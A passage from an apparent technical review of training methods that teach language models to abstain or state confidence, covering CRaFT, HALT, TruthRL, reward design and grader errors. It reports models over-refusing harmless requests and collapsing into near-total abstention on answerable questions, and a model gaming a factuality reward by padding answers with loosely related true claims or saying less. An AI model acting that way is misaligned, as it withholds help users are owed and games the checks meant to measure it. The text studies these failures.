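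In a static conflict, nearly identical questions have opposite labels. Suppose ten questions about the capitals of small districts produce almost the same activations, and the model passes the cut-off on four of them, so the training data contains four answers and six abstentions. If the model can't tell the questions apart, it fits the data best by giving "I don't know" a 60% probability on each. With greedy decoding, it then abstains on all ten and loses four right answers. Zhu and colleagues compared the activations for each abstention example with those for every answered example, and often found a near-identical match. Their training sets also contained four abstentions for every answer, which probably makes this problem worse.

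In a dynamic conflict, a label becomes outdated during training. Suppose the model initially names Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District in three out of ten attempts, so the question is labelled "I don't know". Fine-tuning gets the model used to short, direct answers, and partway through training, it would answer correctly seven times out of ten. The label hasn't changed, so the rest of the training teaches the model to withhold a fact it can now recall.

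To measure how often labels become outdated, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then tested it again. Up to 69% of the MMLU questions below the cut-off scored higher afterwards. On TriviaQA, 12% to 23% did, depending on the number of examples. The MMLU figure overstates the problem because the score is the probability of the right option, so even a rise from 0.30 to 0.31 counts. TriviaQA scores are the share of correct answers in ten samples, so they change only in steps of 0.1.

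Their remedy, CRaFT, selects examples more carefully:

1. Measure correctness and certainty for each question. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions with the highest correctness and certainty, then measure correctness again. This is called rehearsal training.
3. Treat questions above the cut-off as candidates for answers and questions below it as candidates for abstention. Drop any abstention candidate whose correctness rose in rehearsal.
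4. Keep the answer candidates with the highest certainty and the abstention candidates with the lowest.
5. Replace the answers to the abstention candidates with "I don't know" and fine-tune the original model on both groups.

Step 3 deals with stale labels, and step 4 leaves a gap between the two groups so that fewer similar questions get opposite labels. Step 3 is worth checking when reproducing the method, because the published algorithm also drops candidates whose correctness did not change. With sampled answers, that would include every question the model never gets right. A drawback of step 4 is that CRaFT tends to leave out the confident errors that Meta's process targets, because a wrong answer that the model repeats every time has high certainty.

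The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B Instruct. One set of models was trained on MMLU and another on TriviaQA. Natural Questions and the science exam ARC-Challenge test whether the training transfers.

| Version | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 / 33.1 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| Original, prompt permits abstention | 50.0 / 17.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
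| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5 / 30.5 | 80.3 / 19.7 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 21.0 / 48.5 |
| Basic recipe | 63.9 / 21.6 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-abstention, but it gave fewer right answers than the basic recipe in seven of eight comparisons across two models. Its advantage is that it removes more errors. On MMLU, the basic recipe improves on the original model if L is above 0.25, but CRaFT improves on the basic recipe only if L is above 0.88. Over-abstention doesn't explain all the lost answers. CRaFT lost 23 points on TriviaQA, and ordinary fine-tuning, with no abstentions in the data, accounted for 12 of them.

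### Abstaining on part of an answer

All these methods treat an answer as a single unit, but a biography or a proof can be right in some places and wrong in others. HALT, from Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, a paper at the ICLR conference, teaches a model to give the parts it can produce and leave out the rest:

1. Put each training prompt to the pretrained model, with four solved examples in front.
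2. Split the response into fragments, such as single claims in a biography, sentences in a medical answer, steps in a calculation or lines of code.
3. Have a stronger model, Llama 3 405B, find the wrong fragments with the help of a reference solution or the person's Wikipedia article.
4. In a biography, delete the wrong claims. In the other tasks, where each fragment builds on earlier ones, cut the response at the first error and write "Unsure from here".
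5. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the edited responses.

Suppose a model writes three sentences about Toledo District, saying that it is the southernmost district of Belize, that its capital is Belmopan, and that it borders Guatemala. HALT deletes the second sentence, which is false, and keeps the other two. Now suppose the model has to work out how long a train takes to travel 240 km if it covers 150 km in two hours. The model correctly computes a speed of 75 km/h, but then divides 240 by 75 and gets 3.4 hours instead of 3.2, which it converts to 3 hours 24 minutes. HALT keeps only the speed and adds "Unsure from here", because the conversion uses the wrong result from the division.

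A developer can adjust how cautious the model becomes. Franzmeyer and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and ranked them by the share of fragments that were correct. Building the training examples from a lower-ranked response teaches the model to write less and be right more often, while using a higher-ranked one has the opposite effect. They excluded the worst responses because training on these could produce a model that got almost nothing right. For Llama 3 70B, the choice moved correctness by about 17 points in either direction. Each setting requires its own training run, so a user can't change it when asking a question.

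This ranking is an indirect test of what the model can do reliably. HALT doesn't check whether a particular claim recurs across samples, so a lucky guess in the chosen response stays in the training data. Recall Rewrite checks each claim more strictly, by asking five questions about it. Compared with human labels, the grader also misjudged an average of 0.27 of 9.6 claims per biography and 1.14 of 7.9 lines per program.

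Franzmeyer and colleagues used HALT, set for high correctness, to train a single Llama 3 70B model on biographies, mathematics, medicine and code. On average, 87% of the fragments it wrote were correct, up from 51% with ordinary fine-tuning. But it supplied only about 25% of the fragments needed for a full answer. The paper reports completeness of 53% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which implies that ordinary fine-tuning supplied about 47%.

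If these averages held for a task that needs 100 fragments, ordinary fine-tuning would produce about 47 correct and 45 wrong, and HALT about 25 correct and 4 wrong. HALT would be the better choice if L were above roughly 0.5. Less cautious settings lose fewer correct fragments. Across all models and tasks, HALT raised the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness by an average of 4% over the comparison methods. Simply shortening responses to the same length did much worse, so the model had learned something about which parts to leave out.

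Readers may not always prefer the result. In a comparison on 578 prompts, GPT-5 chose a moderately cautious HALT model over the base model for 66.0% of biographies, but for only 42–45% of responses in the other tasks. For those tasks, a second version keeps the whole response and marks everything from the first error on as "Uncertain". Its unmarked fragments were about as reliable as those HALT keeps, and the full response was about as complete as with ordinary fine-tuning. This version suits programmers who would rather fix a doubtful line than write it from scratch.

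### What happens inside the model

Fine-tuning can build on a tendency to abstain that a model already has. In 2025, Anthropic traced the computations inside its Claude model and found that Claude declines to answer by default. A group of features, which are patterns of activation with an identifiable meaning, produces a "can't answer" response. Features that represent a known person or thing suppress that response. For example, a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these features, so Claude answers.

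This override is sometimes a mistake, as IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes. A review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the default even if the model lacks the fact the user wants, and the model then guesses. The circuit responds to the name's familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the answer. This fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that misleading associations cause a larger share of errors on popular subjects.

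Models also decline requests on safety grounds, and this behaviour is connected to abstention. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which calls for abstention, and another for that of a real private individual, which calls for refusal. Each has a similarly worded control that the model should answer. At each layer, they averaged the difference in activations between the declined prompts and their controls, separately for abstention and refusal, to get one direction for each.

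In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the abstention and refusal directions peaked at 0.70–0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A probe trained to recognise refusals also recognised abstentions with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on abstentions recognised refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The two differed most clearly in the last layers, where abstention was associated with words about availability and uncertainty, and refusal with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason. But their knowledge prompts mostly concern things that don't exist or that nobody could verify, so the result may not hold for real facts that a model hasn't learned.

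The overlap affects training in practice. Son and colleagues used CRaFT to teach abstention and FalseReject to teach safety. FalseReject trains a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look dangerous. The results for Llama 3 8B show how much the order of training matters.

| Training | TriviaQA, right / wrong | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
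|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% / 19.8% | 21.4% | 26.4% | 62.9% |
| Abstention only | 51.6% / 8.7% | 31.4% | 59.6% | 65.5% |
| Abstention, then safety | 57.5% / 12.0% | 69.4% | 15.2% | 61.8% |
| Safety, then abstention | 42.2% / 8.3% | 95.4% | 74.8% | 46.6% |
| Both mixed together | 37.9% / 14.2% | 70.8% | 16.0% | 55.4% |

Abstention training alone more than doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama refused, but lowered it for Gemma 2 9B. Teaching abstention first and safety second gave the best balance in all three model families. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model more reluctant to respond in general, and that later abstention training reinforces this reluctance before the model learns to be selective. A simpler explanation is that the safety data, FalseReject, includes many examples of answering harmless requests, so training on it last corrects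 the excess caution from abstention training. It also undoes some of the abstention. On Natural Questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 42.1% to 21.0% after abstention training, then rose to 34.7% after safety training.

### Tracing abstention to single training examples

A developer may also want to know which examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set make a model more or less likely to abstain. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example z, the influence is

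I(z) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here f measures the probability the model assigns to abstaining responses to 300 chosen questions, ℓ(z) is the training loss on the example, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight in training will increase abstention.

In one example with a high score, the user asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer explained that she is fictional. In another with a very low score, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer compared them at length. Training on the second example teaches a model to respond fluently even when the user has given it the option of saying it does not know.

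Luo and colleagues took 2.5% of the training data from either end of the ranking and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Replacing them with abstentions made the models abstain more often on questions with no known answer, while replacing them with direct answers made the models abstain less. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had smaller effects in both cases.

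The effects also changed during training. Rewriting examples that already favoured abstention often produced a large early shift that then faded. Rewriting examples that worked against abstention tended to have a slower, growing effect, except in Gemma 3 4B. The results imply that, for a developer whose model rarely abstains, editing a few well-chosen responses can do more than filtering the data. The main test used questions that nobody can answer, of the kind collected in AbstentionBench, so it doesn't show that the same edits help a model recognise when it lacks a fact that others know.

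### Transfer to new subjects

Zhang and colleagues describe abstention as a "meta-skill" that carries over from one task to another. In their tests on subjects missing from the training data, R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. Training on five datasets together also improved the ranking of answers on a sixth dataset not used in training. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the tuned models abstained 87–99% of the time, but models that abstain readily on any question could also reach these rates.

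Yang and colleagues' method with one label per sampled answer transferred well to clear cases. The model abstained on 86% of questions about scientific papers published after its training, and withheld only 9% of its previously correct answers on a set of easy questions. On the Google questions, which mix familiar and obscure facts, prudence stayed close to its level on trivia, but over-caution rose from 15.9% to 24.4%.

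Zhu and colleagues score a model by its percentage of right answers minus L times its percentage of wrong ones, where L is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. The original model therefore scores 0, and so would a version of it that withheld answers at random. CRaFT scored 34.0 on MMLU and 21.4 on ARC-Challenge, so part of what it learned from the first multiple-choice exam carried over to the second. After training on TriviaQA, it scored 21.5 on that dataset but only 0.4 on Natural Questions, where its right answers fell by 53% and its wrong ones by 54%, much as if it had withheld answers at random. The original model scored 5.0 when the prompt told it that it could abstain. With Llama 2 7B, CRaFT did slightly better than the prompt, at 6.5 against 4.8.

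HALT adds little evidence on this question, because its test prompts came from the same four domains as its training data. Luo and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Feng and colleagues that abstention learned through instruction tuning generalises poorly across domains. Together, these results suggest that fine-tuning transfers the habit of abstaining more reliably than the ability to choose when to abstain, which is consistent with the limited discrimination that Yona and colleagues describe.

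A developer should therefore include every subject the system will cover in the training questions, and measure lost answers separately for each. The break-even penalty can differ considerably even between similar tests. CRaFT scores higher than the original Llama 3 model on MMLU if the penalty L is above 0.57, but on ARC-Challenge only if L is above 0.96.

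## Reinforcement learning that stops rewarding guesses

For supervised fine-tuning, a developer must label in advance which questions the model should answer with "I don't know", and these labels can become outdated as the model changes. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels, because a grader scores the model's current answers. Whether this teaches the model to abstain depends on how the score for abstaining compares with the score for a wrong answer.

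### How one update treats "I don't know"

During training, developers usually reward accuracy alone, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model learns to guess because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer. MIT researcher Mehul Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that the standard approach "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know".

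*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) changes the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which, like the updates in AdaSearch, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with 2 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 1 abstention.

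| Response | Usual reward | Minus the average (0.25) | TruthRL reward | Minus the average (−0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right answer | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.375 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |
| The abstention | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |

The update discourages the abstention exactly as much as an error under the usual reward, but encourages the abstention and discourages the errors under TruthRL's. GRPO normally also divides these values by the group's standard deviation, which changes the abstention's value to −0.58 under the usual reward and +0.44 under TruthRL's.

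TruthRL's reward reinforces an abstention whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. In a group with 5 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 1 abstention, the average reward would be +0.375, so the abstention would get −0.375. The update therefore favors abstaining on a question when the model's current answers to it are right less than half the time, which is the threshold for L = 1. Wei and colleagues also tried adding fixed labels. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked the question as unknown if all were wrong, and gave the model a reward of 1 for abstaining on it. The average net score fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

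If none of the eight responses in a group is an abstention, the update can't reward abstaining. A model that abstains 1% of the time will produce at least one abstention in only 8% of groups.

### TruthRL's results

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and on three other sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, for which the source was Wikipedia. Llama 3.3 70B graded the answers. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over the four test sets.

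| Training | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, with retrieval | Qwen, no retrieval | Qwen, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 | 38.6 / 46.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 / 75.2 | 41.1 / 58.9 | 21.3 / 78.7 | 40.9 / 59.1 |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" as the answer to unknown questions | 19.9 / 33.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 37.7 / 35.6 |
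| RLKF, an earlier reinforcement learning method for abstention | 24.9 / 34.7 | 37.0 / 35.4 | 16.5 / 39.1 | 31.3 / 18.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy only | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

The accuracy-only version gives a reward of −1 instead of 0 for anything but a right answer, but the effect is the same because GRPO subtracts the average reward and scales the result. This version produced the most right answers in every column and almost no abstentions. TruthRL had the highest net score in every column, also ahead of two other baselines (standard training on human preferences, and imitation of the model's own successful reasoning). Compared with the accuracy-only version, its share of right answers was 6 to 10 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 29 to 58 points lower, so it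 is the better choice at any L above about 0.3. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, its net score was just below zero, so a system that always abstained would have scored slightly higher.

On the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL's Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5%, while the accuracy-only version was wrong on nearly all of them. TruthRL also transferred better than fine-tuning with fixed labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the 83.0% solved by the model before training.

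Scoring fresh answers throughout training seems to help. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, left Llama's average net score with retrieval at −10.1. Renewing the set after each round raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth. TruthRL, which scores fresh answers throughout, reached 25.6. Adding a reward for the quality of the model's reasoning did not raise the net score on CRAG.

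### Choosing the reward for abstaining

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. Raising r therefore raises the threshold for answering. Wei and colleagues tested three values of r with Llama on CRAG, using retrieval. Scores at different penalties can be calculated from their results.

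| r | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1/3 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | +48.7 | +30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | +50.1 | +37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | +45.2 | +34.7 | +3.1 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge by net score, which assumes a wrong-answer penalty (L) of 1. At L = 3, which matches a confidence threshold of 0.75, a reward of 0.5 does best. The negative reward didn't do best even at L = 1/3, although the gap there is small.

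*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more values on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" added as an option. The cells give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| r | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, abstention allowed | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
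| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At r = −0.5, neither model abstained. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and has an expected reward of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so abstaining earns no more than guessing.

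Jha and colleagues report that abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 cut errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. They preferred the low end of that range for Granite and the high end for Qwen, so neither model supports the whole range. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% without an "I don't know" option to 10.3%, but its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. Compared with letting the untrained Qwen abstain, training removed 17.0 points of wrong answers and 17.4 points of right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about as much harm as a right answer does good (L above about 1). The test had around 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

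### When the model never tries abstaining

The same reward failed to teach abstention on open questions. On competition mathematics problems, the untrained Granite model abstained on 0.03% even when the prompt allowed it. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.25, the model answered 66.0% correctly, up from 49.6%, but it never abstained.

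Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". The final model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. In another version, they replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. That model ended with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong, even though this method should have taught it more about its own limits. They suspect that the fine-tuning examples contained too many abstentions, around 60%, for the model to recover afterwards.

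The supervised examples solved the exploration problem, but even the better of the two versions lowered correct answers by 31 points compared with reinforcement learning alone, while lowering wrong answers by 8. That trade is worthwhile only if L is above about 3.9. Jha and colleagues suggest using a smaller share of abstentions, perhaps 10–20%, in the random version.

### The hallucination tax of reasoning training

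Much reinforcement learning aims to improve reasoning and ignores abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this training affects models' responses to questions that have no answer as asked. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with the usual reward. All four models abstained less afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

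In one test problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, which determines the answer. The test version omits that detail, so many answers fit. The trained model made the error of assuming there were originally 18 numbers and answered 37.

To restore abstention, Shi and colleagues mixed altered problems of this kind into the training data. OpenAI's o3-mini altered the problems by deleting a key fact, making it vague or adding an impossible condition. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when altered problems made up 10% of the training data.

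| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstained on altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Solved, GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Solved, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Solved, AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% |

A 1% share had little effect. A 50% share produced still more abstention but reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, barely changed at 10% and needed at least 30% to change substantially.

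The result on factual questions doesn't establish that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though Shi and colleagues interpret it as evidence that they had. The experiment included no answerable factual questions, so a model that abstained on every factual question would also score close to 100%. The reward also gives no credit for abstaining on a hard but answerable problem, so it still encourages guessing there. In a manual check of 300 samples, about 13% of o3-mini's alterations were faulty, so the training sometimes rewarded the model for abstaining without good reason. *Abstain-R1* (2026) extends this kind of reward to explaining what an unanswerable question lacks.

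### Rewarding the facts in a long answer

Long answers need a reward based on their separate claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use a checker called VeriScore that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence and decides whether it supports each claim. If T is the number of claims and F the number with support, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + a × ln(1 + F) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

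The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and the developer chooses the weights a and b. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The original checker took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six test sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

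| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
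| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

GPT-4o's preferences suggest that readers would least like the version with the highest precision. It had learned to fill its answers with true but loosely related statements. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely removed this behaviour, and the paper's main model uses only precision and relevance.

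Models can also avoid the checker's penalties by giving less information, since an answer with a single safe fact has perfect precision. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as a critical failure and proposes countermeasures. Chen and colleagues' formula adds 1 to T, which helps because a single true claim then scores only 0.5 for precision, while nine true claims score 0.9.

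The formula also sets a threshold for including a claim. Adding one with a chance p of being supported changes the expected precision term from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), which raises it if p > F/(T + 1). A model with 30 supported claims out of 40 should add another only if it is at least 73% sure. But if the model knows nothing about the subject, F is 0 and any guess is worth including. A completely false biography and an "I don't know" both get 0 for precision, so only the relevance judge can score the abstention higher. The reward therefore improves answers about partly known subjects more reliably than it teaches a model to decline unknown ones. Chen and colleagues also did not have people check the results. They used different grading models in training and in the final test, but both followed the VeriScore method, so the trained model may have learned some of its quirks.

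### Collapse into constant abstention

Granite's 100% abstention at r = 0.3 is an example of a wider problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Before training, about 70% of the model's answers were right, so at L = 2.34 answering every question would earn the same average reward as always abstaining.

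| L | Threshold | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 1–3% |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 99% or more |

At L = 9.4, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which it should still have answered. At the lower penalties, it answered most problems that fell below the threshold. The penalty thus mostly determined whether the model answered or abstained across the whole test, rather than which questions it answered. At L = 2.9, the model kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems rose above 75% within 40 steps, before abstention could become widespread.

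Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model gets stuck abstaining. If a is the probability that the model attempts a question, the reward gradient on the choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to a(1 − a). Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should move it back towards answering, but the penalty's gradient contains the same factor. Both gradients therefore nearly vanish once the model almost always abstains, as the factor falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.001 at a = 0.001.

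The training curve can suggest progress even while the model stops answering questions it could get right. With a penalty of L = 9 for each wrong answer, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 per question. That average rises towards 0 as the model abstains more.

Che and colleagues' proof assumes that answering everything loses points on average, and that the decision to answer depends on a limited signal shared by all questions, so that pressure to abstain on hard questions spreads to easy ones. Ordinary language models don't fully satisfy these assumptions, but in their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped this collapse. Collapse also isn't inevitable when a model starts out losing points. In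 the TruthRL study, a Qwen model without retrieval got 30.6% of CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong before training, but still answered about a third of them after training.

GRPO also distorts the penalty by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth is wrong, with L = 9. The average reward is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98, so the wrong answer gets a scaled reward of −2.65. If the eighth response is right instead, it gets +2.65. Both figures are the same for any L because the division cancels the size of the penalty. In such groups the model learns a threshold of 50%, although the developer intended 90%. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids this distortion but doesn't prevent collapse, which occurred when Bottman and Oblomkov trained without the division.

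A developer can reduce the risk of excessive abstention by monitoring how often the model abstains on questions the original model answered reliably, as well as the average reward. AWA-RL, which Zhang and colleagues developed for search agents, lowers the reward for abstaining when the agent does it too often. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest another approach, based on a logic task in which the model can either make an attempt that a program checks or give an unchecked answer for a guaranteed reward. When they first trained the model to make valid attempts and then lowered the reward for them, it still chose the attempt at least 67% of the time. Models trained with the lower reward from the start ended up choosing it only 4% to 15% of the time. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small error penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, but they didn't test that.

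### Errors in the grader

A grader that rejects right answers also causes over-abstention. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model-based grader with a simple rule-based one, Llama's wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but its net score was −3.6, which means it no longer gave any right answers and abstained on about 96% of questions.

If a grader accepts a share g of right answers and a share h of wrong ones, the model is rewarded as if its chance of being right were

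pg + (1 − p)h

Suppose a strict text match accepts 60% of right answers and no wrong ones. A question the model answers correctly 80% of the time then appears to have a success rate of 48%. This is below the 50% threshold for answering at L = 1, so the model learns to abstain. A lenient grader has the opposite effect. If it accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the model learns to answer whenever its true chance of being right is above 40%. Developers should therefore measure both error rates on a hand-graded sample before training, because these errors shift the threshold just as a change in L does.

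### Caution fixed in training

Even a well-trained model is only as cautious as its reward made it. With retrieval, TruthRL's Llama model was right on 70% of the questions it attempted. That is good enough at L = 1, but at L = 9 the model would lose about 125 points per 100 questions, and a user would do better with no answers at all. Retraining for each use is expensive and may not work. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining, their model's abstention rate rose from 15% to 34%. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that retraining a TruthRL model with different rewards barely changed the share of questions it answered.

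They also tested whether TruthRL teaches models to choose better when to abstain. Across three models and three factual question sets, they compared it with the untrained model plus an external filter that withheld answers with high semantic entropy. They set the filter so that both systems answered the same share of questions. For both systems, about 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. TruthRL's advantage came from giving better answers to the questions it attempted.

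Another approach is to train for accuracy alone and use a separate filter to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. They then fitted a probe to the trained model's activations to score its answers, and withheld those below a chosen threshold. At equal answer rates, the share of given answers that were wrong was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning. The advantage over TruthRL is small, but the user can change the threshold without retraining the model. The method needs access to activations and graded examples. The probe must also be refitted after training, because accuracy training often weakens the model's own confidence signals.

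Another option is to let the model decide when to abstain, using a threshold set by the user. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to estimate its chance of being right and to abstain when the estimate falls below that threshold. Che and colleagues similarly propose that the model always answer and report its confidence, and that abstention be applied only at deployment. Their reward includes correctness as well as confidence, and leaving out correctness can bring back the collapse into abstention. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), two rewards based on confidence alone drove a 4-billion-parameter model to abstain on about 99% of mathematics problems.

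## Training a model to state how confident it is

Abstention discards right answers along with wrong ones. A model that states its confidence can instead give all its answers and let the reader, or a program with a threshold, decide which to use.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* told models to end each response with one line giving the answer and another giving a confidence between 0 and 1. Some models had learned to stop after the answer, so in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added the start of a sentence about confidence for the model to complete with a number.

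The confidence levels that models state are usually too high. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a reward for accuracy alone. The model got 63% of the test questions right but stated 90–100% confidence in almost all its answers. On other question sets, only about 30% of the answers it gave with 80–90% confidence were right.
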